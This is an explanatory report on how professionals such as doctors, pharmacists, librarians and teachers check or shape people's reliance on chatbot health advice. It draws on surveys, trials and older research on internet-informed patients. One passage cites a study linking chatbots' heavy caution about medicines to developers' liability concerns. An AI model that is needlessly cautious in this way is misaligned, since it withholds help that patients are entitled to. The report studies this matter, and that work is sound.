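# How Doctors, Pharmacists, Librarians and Teachers Shape Public Reliance on AI Advice

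## What does it mean for a professional to mediate chatbot advice?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions that people used to take to a doctor, pharmacist, librarian or teacher, and many people now ask a chatbot and a professional the same question. A professional who learns what the chatbot said may be able to change how the person acts on it. Whether professionals find out what the chatbot said, how they respond, and whether their response leaves people better off are separate questions, and there is little direct evidence on the last.

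In *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, Rossillo describes a patient of Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist at Columbia University. The patient developed symptoms of low sodium and gave ChatGPT a list of her medicines. It advised her to stop one that could cause the problem. She did, and her sodium had stabilised by her next visit. Han learned what she had done only afterwards.

If she had brought the explanation to Han before changing how she took the medicine, he could have ignored it, endorsed it, corrected it, or explained how the drug might lower sodium and what else it was doing for her. The advice seems to have been right, so a doctor who dismissed it would have harmed her. Han himself worried about what would happen if the advice were wrong and nobody asked him.

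A professional in Han's position is an intermediary, someone who stands between a person and a source of advice and can recommend, explain, check or correct it. Much depends on disclosure, which means that the person tells the professional they consulted a chatbot and what answer they got.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Han's patient relied on ChatGPT, whatever she might have said about trusting it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,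 2026) adds that someone with little trust in a system may have to rely on it anyway. A survey in which most people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence about how many of them act on a chatbot's answers.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
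|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table leaves out what the person believed beforehand. Someone who had already decided to stop a medicine, and then got the same advice from a chatbot, is counted in the top left cell even though the advice changed nothing. To avoid this, most experimenters ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They also found that only two of the 22 included people with expertise in the subject or in AI, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well a doctor or a pharmacist would do.

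A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because it can rise when people simply follow more advice, right or wrong. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only the overall advice made the appropriate choice 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, against 43.8%). Its score was higher because most of the advice was right, and a participant who followed all of it would have scored 75%. If only a quarter of the advice had been right, the same rates would have given the second group the lower score, 45.9% against 49.8%.

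These definitions work best for doses, diagnoses, citations and arithmetic, because they depend on the question having a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may not have one.

### Why people defer to advice they cannot check

Patients who need medical advice usually cannot tell reliably whether it is right. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is normal and that deferring to an expert can still be rational. The layperson has not done the inquiry behind the expert's opinion and may lack the training to do it. She often cannot judge the expert's evidence, and sometimes cannot follow it, but she can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig even holds that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on independence in everything would end up with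 cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experience does not close the gap either. Economists call medical care and car repair credence goods because the client often cannot verify the type or quality of the service even after receiving it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Han's patient could see that her sodium had recovered, but she could not tell from that whether stopping the drug was the best way to achieve it, or what she had given up by stopping.

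Hardwig's argument works most smoothly when the layperson knows whom to defer to. If a chatbot's answer and a doctor's opinion conflict, she has to choose between them, without the knowledge that would settle the matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analyses the human version of this problem, a novice facing two rival experts, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments each side gives;
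- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, credentials included;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Some items on the list apply to chatbots better than others. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of mastery because a skilled debater can produce them without it, and a chatbot's replies are fluent whether or not they are correct. He also doubts that agreement adds much when the extra voices repeat the original one, which suggests that asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to get a second opinion. Interests can influence advice from both professionals and chatbots. Doctors may earn money from what they prescribe, while *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) links chatbots' heavy caution about medicines to developers' concern with legal liability. Track records would be useful, but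 clients struggle to compile them for credence goods.

So there is a role for someone who can judge the advice itself, but people no longer have to go through that person to get advice.

### Intermediaries, disintermediation and apomediation

Eysenbach (2007), in *From Intermediation to Disintermediation and Apomediation*, named this change when the web was the new source. An intermediary, in his sense, is a gatekeeper who filters information before it reaches the person, which he calls upstream filtering. Disintermediation means cutting out the middleman, and his examples of middlemen include librarians, pharmacists, health professionals and travel agents. Apomediation, a term he coined from a prefix meaning "away from", is guidance by people or tools, such as other patients or consumer ratings, that stand by and steer a person towards credible information she could have reached without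 them. The filtering happens downstream, after she has access.

*Medicine 2.0* (Eysenbach, 2008) describes intermediaries as necessary and apomediaries as optional, and adds that people move back and forth between the two. Eysenbach hypothesized that intermediaries would suit acutely ill or inexperienced patients, and that apomediaries would suit people with chronic conditions who know their illness well. He had written in 2007 that researchers had largely not explored whether apomediaries filter information as successfully as doctors do.

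Chatbots don't fit neatly into the scheme. A person who asks ChatGPT instead of a doctor has bypassed a middleman, which is disintermediation. *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation* extends Eysenbach's terms from information to decisions and uses "disintermediative" for a similar situation, in which someone bypasses professionals and goes to health resources of their own choosing. But a chatbot selects and words its output for the person, which is closer to upstream filtering than to pointing towards sources. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, a study of Chinese users (Ding and Wang, 2026), suggests that generative AI may itself function as an "informational intermediary". The doctor has become optional and so resembles an apomediary.

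Here, "intermediary" means only the human professional, whether or not people need one to get the advice. Eysenbach's distinction still affects what that professional can achieve, because a gatekeeper sees all the advice people receive through them, while a professional people can bypass sees only what they choose to bring.

### Before, during and after

A professional can act before anyone asks the chatbot anything. Nina Suda, a diabetes specialist whom Rossillo also interviewed, has recommended that some patients photograph their meals and let AI help count the carbohydrates so they can match their insulin dose. A librarian or doctor can also write an information prescription, a written or electronic referral to a particular information source. A teacher can show a class how to test a chatbot's answer against a textbook.

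Acting while someone uses a chatbot means supervising that use. This comes naturally in a classroom, where the teacher is present, but is rare in medicine, where people mostly consult chatbots alone. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026) observe in *Rethinking Health Agents* that the resulting advice is often invisible to clinicians and disconnected from the patient's records. They propose AI that works within the care relationship, with summaries that the patient, parent and clinician can see. Their example is a fictional teenager with kidney disease, so it illustrates a design idea but does not show that the arrangement works.

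Most people probably picture a professional checking the advice after the chatbot has given it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes how a clinician might do this well. The clinician asks the patient for the prompt, the data she entered, the complete answer, and anything she has already done about it, then asks what she found convincing or worrying. The clinician responds only after hearing this, keeping what is correct, identifying the particular defect, supplying missing context and explaining how the options have changed.

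Mediating chatbot advice may mostly mean supplying missing context, because advice can be accurate in general and still wrong for a particular person. Eysenbach noted in 2007 that when doctors complained about patients' internet printouts, the main problem was that the information did not apply to the patient, more than that it was bad.

A professional can respond participatively, by working through what the patient found, or defensively, by discouraging her from searching. Patients in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* described reactions ranging from an offer to review the material together to a request to stop using such tools.

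### A simple model of what checking can achieve

Some arithmetic helps to show how these pieces fit together. It is an illustration only; no study supplied the formula or the numbers. Let

- *e* be the share of chatbot advice that is wrong;
- *r* be reach, the share of cases in which a professional hears of the advice and the person believes what the professional says about it;
- *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong advice that the professional recognises as wrong;
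- *w* be the false overruling rate, the share of right advice that the professional rejects.

Assume that people otherwise follow the chatbot. With no professional involved, the share of wrong decisions is simply *e*. Where a professional does get involved, catching wrong advice removes *ec* of the errors, and rejecting right advice adds (1 − *e*)*w* new ones. This happens only in the share *r* of cases, so the share of wrong decisions left is

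*e* − *r*[*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*].

If *e* = 0.20, *r* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1, then out of 100 patients, 20 have wrong advice and 80 have right advice. The professional reaches half of each group, 10 and 40. The professional catches the wrong advice for 8 of the 10 and talks 4 of the 40 out of right advice, so wrong decisions fall from 20 to 16.

That is a modest benefit from a professional who spots four errors in five. Perfect detection (*c* = 1) would only lower the figure to 14. It would fall to 12 if reach doubled, so that every patient disclosed the advice and believed the reply, or if reach stayed the same and the professional never overruled right advice. False overruling matters this much because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in the example, an imbalance that grows as chatbots improve. If the professional rejected 20% of right advice instead of 10%, the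 benefit would disappear.

The formula describes checking advice afterwards, but it can also account for the other points at which professionals act. Steering someone to a better tool lowers *e*. Supervision during use raises reach, since the professional sees the advice as it arrives. Teaching weakens the assumption that people otherwise follow the chatbot, because it aims to help them catch some errors unaided.

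That assumption is the weakest part, though it has some support. Luettgau and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that a large majority of users follow chatbots' personal advice even when the stakes are high. But participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials without a professional involved, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Good and bad advice may also reach professionals at different rates. Patients might be quicker to mention an answer that frightened them, or slower to mention one they had already acted on.

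The model also counts every wrong decision as equally bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the worse error in care, arguing that caution is usually safe whereas a confident mistake can lead to a wrong dose. That seems right when rejecting the advice means carrying on safely as before, but it is much less convincing when the advice was to go to hospital that night.

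### How to read the trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who is offered something, such as access to a tool or a lesson. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, and a later gap too large to be luck is an effect of the offer. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered something, including on people who never use it. Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17% of them used it. Access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. If access made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, the whole change came from the 17%, and the effect on them was 4.6 divided by 0.17, or about 27 points. Repeating the offer with similar take-up should produce the smaller effect, because the larger one applies only to the kind of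 patient who accepts. Low reach can also dilute the effect measured in a trial of professional guidance, because a doctor trained to check chatbot advice cannot help patients who never mention it. Trials in education often give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. This unit makes different tests roughly comparable, but whether a 3-point gain matters depends on the test.

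## How many people ask chatbots about health, and how many tell a professional?

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. There is less evidence on how many tell a professional what the chatbot said, and some of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the findings.

### How many people ask

Three national surveys cover the United States. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports one by the Pew Research Center. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, ran another. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports the third, which Gallup ran with West Health, a group of nonprofits.

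| Survey | Dates | Adults | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Do you ever use AI chatbots for any of eight health reasons? | 34% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Have you sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year? | 32% |
| Raynes and Maese (Gallup) | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Have you used AI for health information or advice? | 25% |

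*The questions are paraphrased.*

Many people in Pew's survey used chatbots to understand information they already had from a doctor, with 22% of adults using them to learn more about a diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. A quarter wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. KFF found that 29% of adults had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health, so roughly 13% must have asked about both.

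The time period explains part of the gap between the surveys, since more people should say yes to "ever" than to "in the past year". Pew's list of purposes probably matters as much. No single purpose drew more than 28% of adults, but 34% said yes to at least one. A long list reminds people of uses they might not otherwise count as health advice.

Gallup's results suggest how large this effect can be. Raynes and Maese give no time period for their 25%, and Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, took it to mean the past 30 days. But other figures from the survey imply that more people had used AI for health in that time. Raynes and Maese equate 14% of recent users with 14 million adults, which implies about 100 million recent users, or nearly 40% of adults. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*,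 24% of all respondents had asked about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put that share at 59% among recent users, which also implies that about 40% of adults were recent users. These estimates are inferred, and the topic figures may come from a later round of the survey, but asking about a list of topics seems to have identified many users whom the general question missed.

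The answer scale can also change the figure. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked half of its sample about "an artificial intelligence tool" and the other half about "a large language model", the technical name for the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The wording made little difference to past-year use, which was 52% in *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* and 49% in *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*. But about a fifth of each half chose "just once or twice", an option that prompts people to count a single try. The remaining users, about 30% of the sample, had used AI for health at least monthly.

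KFF (2026) found a similar figure in its May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults, with 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The venture fund Rock Health surveyed 8,000 adults in December 2025 and found that use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

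All of these surveys may miss people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page and think of it as searching the web. These people might sincerely tell a doctor "I googled it." KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information on a search engine in the past year.

Figures from other countries are harder to compare. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, cite a representative Australian survey in which about one in ten adults had used ChatGPT for health information in 2024. In the researchers' own Polish survey, 84% of 1,044 adults had used AI for health, but the researchers recruited mainly through Instagram, starting with invitations from an account about AI. The Chinese hospital trial by Chen and colleagues shows only how many patients took up one tool.

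### Alongside a doctor, or instead of one

Most people seem to use chatbots alongside medical care. Among recent users surveyed by Gallup, 59% said they used AI because they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they like to do it afterwards. In KFF's poll, 28% of users said a major reason they used AI was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider.

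However, KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who asked about their mental health, 58% did not follow up with a mental health professional. These groups make up about 12% and 9% of all adults.

Young adults were less likely to follow up with a doctor. Of all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about physical health, and 21% had asked and not followed up. So about 58% of the young adults who asked did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages.

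It is often reasonable not to follow up with a professional. More of Gallup's recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise than about any other topic, and few questions about protein or stretching need a doctor. KFF's figures don't separate people who had no need to follow up from those who had a worrying symptom and didn't see a professional. Rock Health found a lower rate, with 40% of users reporting that they consulted a provider after asking a chatbot. But its respondents were reporting a range of actions they had taken, so the two results may not conflict.

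Gallup's question came closer than KFF's to measuring whether AI replaces visits to a provider. In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked people whether what AI told them had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." In the 2025 survey, 14% of recent users said yes. However, people had to judge what they would have done without the chatbot, and they may not know.

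West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) adds that 84% of recent users "still saw" a provider. This is probably the share who answered no to the question about skipped visits, which would include people who had no reason to see anyone. If 84% had actually seen a provider within 30 days, that would be surprisingly high, given that KFF found only 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in a whole year.

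King's College London surveyed 2,093 UK adults in late March 2026 and found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service (King's Health Partners, 2026). For mental health, 10% had used AI instead of seeing a trained professional. Among people who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against seeking professional advice because of something in its response. The IET, an engineering institution, reports that a quarter of users gave long NHS waits as a reason for turning to a chatbot, and 39% had been unsure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP.

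Chatbots also lead some people to see a doctor. Among the 519 people in the Polish survey who had used AI before a medical visit, 28% had at some point skipped a visit because the chatbot suggested they didn't need one, but 52% had booked a visit sooner. These percentages probably don't hold for Poland as a whole, but they show why counting only skipped visits is not enough to determine whether chatbots reduce contact with professionals.

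### Who lacks a professional to ask

Some people use a chatbot because they cannot see a professional. The major reasons users gave KFF varied widely by age and income.

| Users of AI for health | Could not afford a provider | No regular provider, or no appointment available |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Under 30 | 29% | 38% |
| 50 and over | 12% | 6% |
| Household income under $40,000 | 32% | 25% |

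KFF had only 458 users in its sample, so its figures for the smaller groups are rough. Gallup found the same pattern for cost in a larger sample. Eurasia Review's *Millions Of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After — And Sometimes Instead Of* reports that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had used AI because they were unable to pay for a visit. The share falls with each higher income bracket, to 2% at $180,000 and above.

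Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and that graduates use them far more than people who left education after high school. But among people who ask, poorer people are more likely to do so because they have no alternative. The gap by insurance status is smaller and runs the other way. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF data showing that 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured adults.

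Other people have a doctor but would rather not ask. Among Gallup's recent users, 21% said a provider had dismissed or ignored them, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Cheaper appointments would not get these patients to take their questions to a doctor, and those who do go may be reluctant to mention the chatbot.

### How many tell a professional

Phreesia, which sells check-in software to medical practices, surveyed 3,322 patients in April 2026 after they had checked in for an appointment. The company's *How AI chatbots are rapidly reshaping patients’ health behaviors* reports that 21% of them used chatbots for health information, and that 48% of those users did not discuss that information with their doctor.

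Phreesia also sells drug companies and other brands ways to reach patients just before an appointment, and its report presents that moment as an opportunity to step in. That pitch is stronger if many patients don't mention their chatbot use. The company doesn't distinguish patients who never mention a chatbot from those who had nothing worth mentioning.

Zocdoc, a doctor-booking service, reports in *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* that more than one patient in five has hidden AI use from a doctor, and that nearly a quarter more would do so. The fieldwork took place in February 2026, according to eMarketer's *Gen Z is most likely to hide AI health use from doctors*. It isn't clear whether the "one in five" is a share of all patients or only of those who use AI. Zocdoc reports that only a little over a quarter of patients have asked AI a health question. If both figures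 describe all patients, most users have hidden their use, but if the first describes only users, most have not. Hiding AI use is narrower than not mentioning it, so Zocdoc's lower figure doesn't contradict Phreesia's.

Researchers with no product to sell found lower rates of disclosure, though in narrower groups. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63% had told nobody, 28% had told a friend, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, so at most 16% had told a physician.

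McBain and colleagues found that young people who were already talking to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have used a chatbot, but found no sign that they were more likely to have told anyone about it. The odds ratio for telling someone was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. This estimate is based on fewer than 200 users, and its confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.35, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible.

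The most extreme figure comes from the Polish survey, in which Wójcik and colleagues asked the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit whether they had told their physician. 12% said yes and 82% said no. The researchers warn against reading this as a disclosure rate because they didn't establish that the visits took place. The share who said no was about the same, 83%, among people who reported never having given up a visit because of AI, so those who had given one up don't seem to explain the high share of noes.

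In both surveys that asked for reasons, people said they feared the doctor's reaction. In Poland, 88% of those who had not told a physician gave this reason, 73% said they did not want to undermine the physician's authority, and three in ten said the physician had not asked. Among the American patients who hide their use, 39% worry that the doctor would judge them and 31% worry that the doctor would dismiss them or what the AI said.

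Zocdoc's parallel survey of 1,000 providers suggests that patients overestimate the risk of telling them. Of these providers, 77% felt positively about patients using AI for medical questions, and nearly four in five wanted patients to tell them about it. But providers may describe themselves to a booking company as more welcoming than they are at the end of a long clinic, and patients who expect to be dismissed may have been dismissed before.

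HIT Consultant reports that 72% of providers say they can tell when a patient has used AI, but providers can't count the patients whose use they didn't notice. Although 83% have had to correct misinformation that a patient got from AI, nobody knows how much wrong advice they missed or never heard, so we can't tell what share they catch.

Patients can tell a doctor what they learned from AI without saying that AI was the source. Adam Rodman, an internist in Boston whom Zocdoc interviewed, finds that they often attribute it to something else. A doctor can still correct a false claim without knowing its source, but will find it harder to work out what the patient left out of the question or what else the chatbot told her.

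Patients expect doctors to be more open about using AI than patients themselves seem to be. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it is extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care.

### The ceiling on a professional's reach

A professional hears about a chatbot's advice only if the person follows up with one and mentions it. KFF found that 58% of people who ask about physical health follow up. If 52% of those discuss the chatbot's answer, as Phreesia's figure implies, a professional hears about the advice in roughly 30% of cases. For mental health, where 42% follow up, the same calculation gives 22%. With the Polish disclosure figure of 12%, the physical-health estimate falls to 7%.

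These products combine figures from surveys of different people, so they are only rough guides. They are also upper limits on reach, because none of the surveys measured whether patients believed what the professional told them. In the earlier example, with 20 wrong answers in 100, a professional who made no mistakes but reached only 30% of cases would correct 6 of the 20. One who reached 7% would correct one or two.

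Counting people rather than questions also overstates how much chatbot advice professionals hear about. Phreesia found that 42% of users ask a chatbot about health at least once a week. Someone who asks 50 questions in a year and raises one with a doctor counts as having followed up, although the doctor heard about only one of them. And people may have acted on the advice before the appointment, like the kidney patient who stopped her medicine.

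The few chatbot answers that reach a doctor are unlikely to be a random sample. Phreesia reports that two in three patients who bring chatbot information to their doctor do so to verify it, so doctors probably hear most about advice that patients already doubt. They are less likely to hear about wrong advice that sounded convincing, which is more dangerous. But patients may also raise serious questions more often than trivial ones, in which case doctors would hear a larger share of the advice that matters most. None of these surveys compared the advice people mentioned with the advice they kept to themselves.

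People don't make up for this by checking the advice themselves, either. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked the information, while 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites, so these users were not unusually trusting of chatbots. The group is tiny and the survey predates most of the recent growth in chatbot use, but it gives little reason to think that other checks catch bad advice that doctors never hear about.

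If every doctor asked every patient about chatbots and every patient answered honestly, the share of people professionals reach after they ask a chatbot about physical health could rise from about 30% towards 58%. For adults under 30, the limit would be nearer 42%. Going higher would require more people to return to a professional after using a chatbot. Professionals can influence those who don't return only by telling them something useful before they ask the chatbot.

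## How did doctors respond to patients who searched the internet?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, doctors had spent more than twenty years seeing patients who looked up their symptoms online. Researchers studied these visits mostly by asking doctors about them, so there is a good record of what doctors thought and how they said they behaved, but much less evidence on what happened to the patients.

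The habit spread quickly. Ferris's *Increased Internet Use for Health Information* summarises a US telephone survey of 6,369 people from 2002–2003. About half (49.5%) said they would want to ask a doctor first for health information, but only 10.9% had done so, while 48.6% had gone to the internet first. Doctors were still the source people trusted most, so this is an early example of people relying on a source they trusted less.

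### What American doctors reported in 2001

For *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, Murray, Lo and colleagues (2003) surveyed a random national sample of US physicians between November 2000 and February 2001. They posted 2,000 questionnaires, each with a $35 cheque, and got 1,050 back, a 53% response rate.

Of these doctors, 85% had seen a patient who brought in information from the internet, though most said fewer than a fifth of their patients had done so. Three quarters thought the growth of online health information was good, and 77% had encouraged patients to look for it, even though 84% rated their patients' ability to appraise a website as only fair or poor. Only 35% had ever referred a patient to a website, so at least 42% had encouraged patients to search without ever suggesting a site.

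Murray and colleagues asked a random half of the sample about the last time a patient had brought in information from the internet, and 430 doctors described such a visit. Of these doctors, 90% thought the patient wanted their opinion, 31% a change of medication, 26% a test and 13% a referral to a specialist. About three quarters judged the information at least somewhat accurate. The doctors did everything the patient wanted in 23% of cases and part of it in 59%.

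Of the doctors who thought a request was inappropriate for the patient's health, 63% still fulfilled some or all of it. Murray and colleagues suspect that these doctors gave in to protect their relationship with the patient or to save time. That may be too harsh, since a doctor who was asked for an opinion and a scan, and gave only the opinion, would count among the 63%. But the result is a problem for the simple model of checking set out earlier, which assumes that a professional who recognises wrong advice also stops the patient from following it.

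Most doctors thought the information patients found online had not harmed the doctor-patient relationship. They said the relationship improved in 38% of visits and worsened in 8%. They were less positive about efficiency, with 38% saying the information made the visit less efficient and 16% saying it made the visit more efficient.

The bad experiences were concentrated among the 17% of doctors who felt that the patient was challenging their authority.

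| Share of doctors who said the information had worsened... | Felt challenged | Did not feel challenged |
|---|---|---|
| the relationship with the patient | 35% | 3% |
| the efficiency of the visit | 71% | 32% |
| the quality of care | 17% | 3% |
| the patient's health | 13% | 2% |

Feeling challenged was the strongest predictor of a worse relationship, with an odds ratio of 14.9 after adjustment for other factors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 35% corresponds to odds of about 0.54 and 3% to about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.5 to 40.5, because few relationships worsened, roughly 24 among the doctors who felt challenged and 10 among the rest.

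Refusing the patient's request also predicted a worse relationship, with an odds ratio of 4.0. None of the 94 doctors who did everything the patient wanted reported damage to the relationship, compared with 27% of those who refused. Correcting bad advice may therefore harm doctors' relationships with their patients, or doctors may at least believe that it does.

These findings do not show that patients are harmed when doctors feel their authority is challenged. Each doctor reported both the feeling and the outcome at the same time, and a visit that went badly for another reason could have affected both answers. Murray and colleagues had no medical records to check whether a request really was inappropriate or whether anyone's health changed. The figures on health are especially uncertain because only about 16 doctors in the whole sample thought the patient's health had suffered.

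### Self-educators and self-diagnosers

Murray and colleagues could not say why some doctors felt challenged. *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* (Ahmad, Hudak and colleagues, 2006) offers part of an answer, based on six focus groups held in 2002 with 48 family physicians in Toronto. The doctors' views of patients depended on what the patients had used the internet for. The doctors liked patients who had read up on an existing diagnosis, partly because they took up little time. Patients who arrived confused or frightened needed more work. The doctors called patients challenging when they had diagnosed or treated themselves, and the doctors then had to defend their own view against a conclusion the patient had already reached.

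Much of the doctors' irritation was about time and money. One described patients arriving with 60 sheets of paper, and another said that $15 a visit didn't cover the time needed to go through it all. Doctors also didn't know which websites were good, and wanted something like a phone book of approved ones.

Some doctors coped by admitting that they didn't know and offering to read the material before a follow-up visit. Others talked of sending the patient to a specialist, charging extra or dropping the patient. One said that most patients "know it's annoying to me" and so had stopped bringing things in, though this presumably didn't stop them from searching.

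A few doctors had learned something from a patient's search. In one case, neither the family doctor nor an ear, nose and throat specialist could explain a patient's vertigo. She found the diagnosis online, along with the only physician in Ontario who dealt with it, and the family doctor referred her.

These groups were much more negative than the national survey. Ahmad and colleagues recruited volunteer doctors from one city and prompted them to discuss internet information as a challenge to medical authority, though also its possible benefits. The groups are therefore better evidence of why some doctors objected than of how many did.

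### Four types of German doctor

Moick and Terlutter (2012) examined whether doctors' own use of the internet explains how they see patients who use it. For *Physicians' Motives for Professional Internet Use and Differences in Attitudes*, they surveyed 287 German general practitioners, orthopaedists and dermatologists online and sorted 274 of them into four types by their reasons for using the internet at work. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

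| Type | Doctors | Positive about patients who bring information | Expects it to be wrong or misunderstood | Feels a loss of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Advocate, who likes its variety and wants to be at the cutting edge | 101 | 5.21 | 5.59 | 2.80 |
| Efficiency-Oriented, who wants fast and easy answers | 93 | 4.27 | 5.44 | 2.60 |
| Driven Self-expressionist, who wants to be visible online | 51 | 4.18 | 5.88 | 3.06 |
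| Internet Critic, who sees little professional use for it | 29 | 3.90 | 4.97 | 2.83 |

The advocates were the most welcoming towards patients who had searched the internet, but they did not think those patients were any better informed. All four types of doctor expected patients to get a good deal wrong, though the critics expected the least error. Doctors' enthusiasm therefore seems to have had little to do with whether they thought patients were right.

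No type reported much loss of authority. This is consistent with the American survey, because an average can be low even when a minority feel strongly. But the sample came from an online panel, which probably had few doctors who disliked the internet.

### Participative and defensive responses

Lu and Schulz (2024), in *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, reviewed 22 studies, including the three just described, and sorted doctors' responses into participative and defensive. Participative doctors looked through the information with the patient, explained how it fitted the diagnosis, admitted the limits of their own knowledge and suggested reliable sites. They also tried to find out what had worried the patient enough to search. Defensive doctors declined to discuss the material, passed the patient to someone else, or dismissed the internet as a source. Some corrected a false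 belief in a way that implied the patient should stop searching, so correcting an error could be participative or defensive, depending on how the doctor did it.

Doctors who approved of patients' searching tended to be participative, and those who disapproved tended to be defensive. But the same doctor could respond either way. In one of the reviewed studies, 17 Swiss physicians said they decided how to respond patient by patient. They became more guarded when a patient seemed disrespectful, unwilling to listen, or poorly informed about health, which they judged partly by the education of the patient or a relative. If other doctors do the same, the patients who most need help with what they have read may be the least likely to get it.

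Nearly all of this evidence comes from doctors describing their own behavior. Only one of the 22 studies used recordings of real consultations. It covered 21 consultations between oncologists and women with breast cancer. The oncologists did many of the things participative doctors say they do, such as pointing patients to good sources and admitting what they didn't know. That is encouraging, but cancer specialists who know they are being recorded may not be typical.

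Doctors said they lacked time, training and knowledge of sites to recommend. In an Israeli survey of 118 family physicians, 58% saw a need for training in internet use. In a Dutch survey of rheumatologists and oncologists, 53% found it hard to keep up with which sites were credible. Lu and Schulz point out that these requests came mainly from doctors who already welcomed informed patients. Nobody seems to have established what defensive doctors would want, or whether they would attend training.

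Doctors were still short of time in 2022, when Wangler and Jansky (2023) surveyed general practitioners in three German states for *Online enquiries and health concerns*. They invited all 10,074 and received 2,532 complete replies. Over half of the respondents (53%) thought regular searching tended to damage the relationship between doctor and patient, and only 19% thought it helped. One in five had seen a patient's care end because of the patient's online searching.

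The two surveys are weak evidence that doctors' views of the internet had worsened since 2001, when only 8% of American doctors reported a worse relationship. The American figure describes one recent visit, while the German one is a general impression, which a few memorable patients can dominate. The German questionnaire was also largely about patients whom searching had frightened, and doctors who had struggled with such patients were probably more likely to fill it in.

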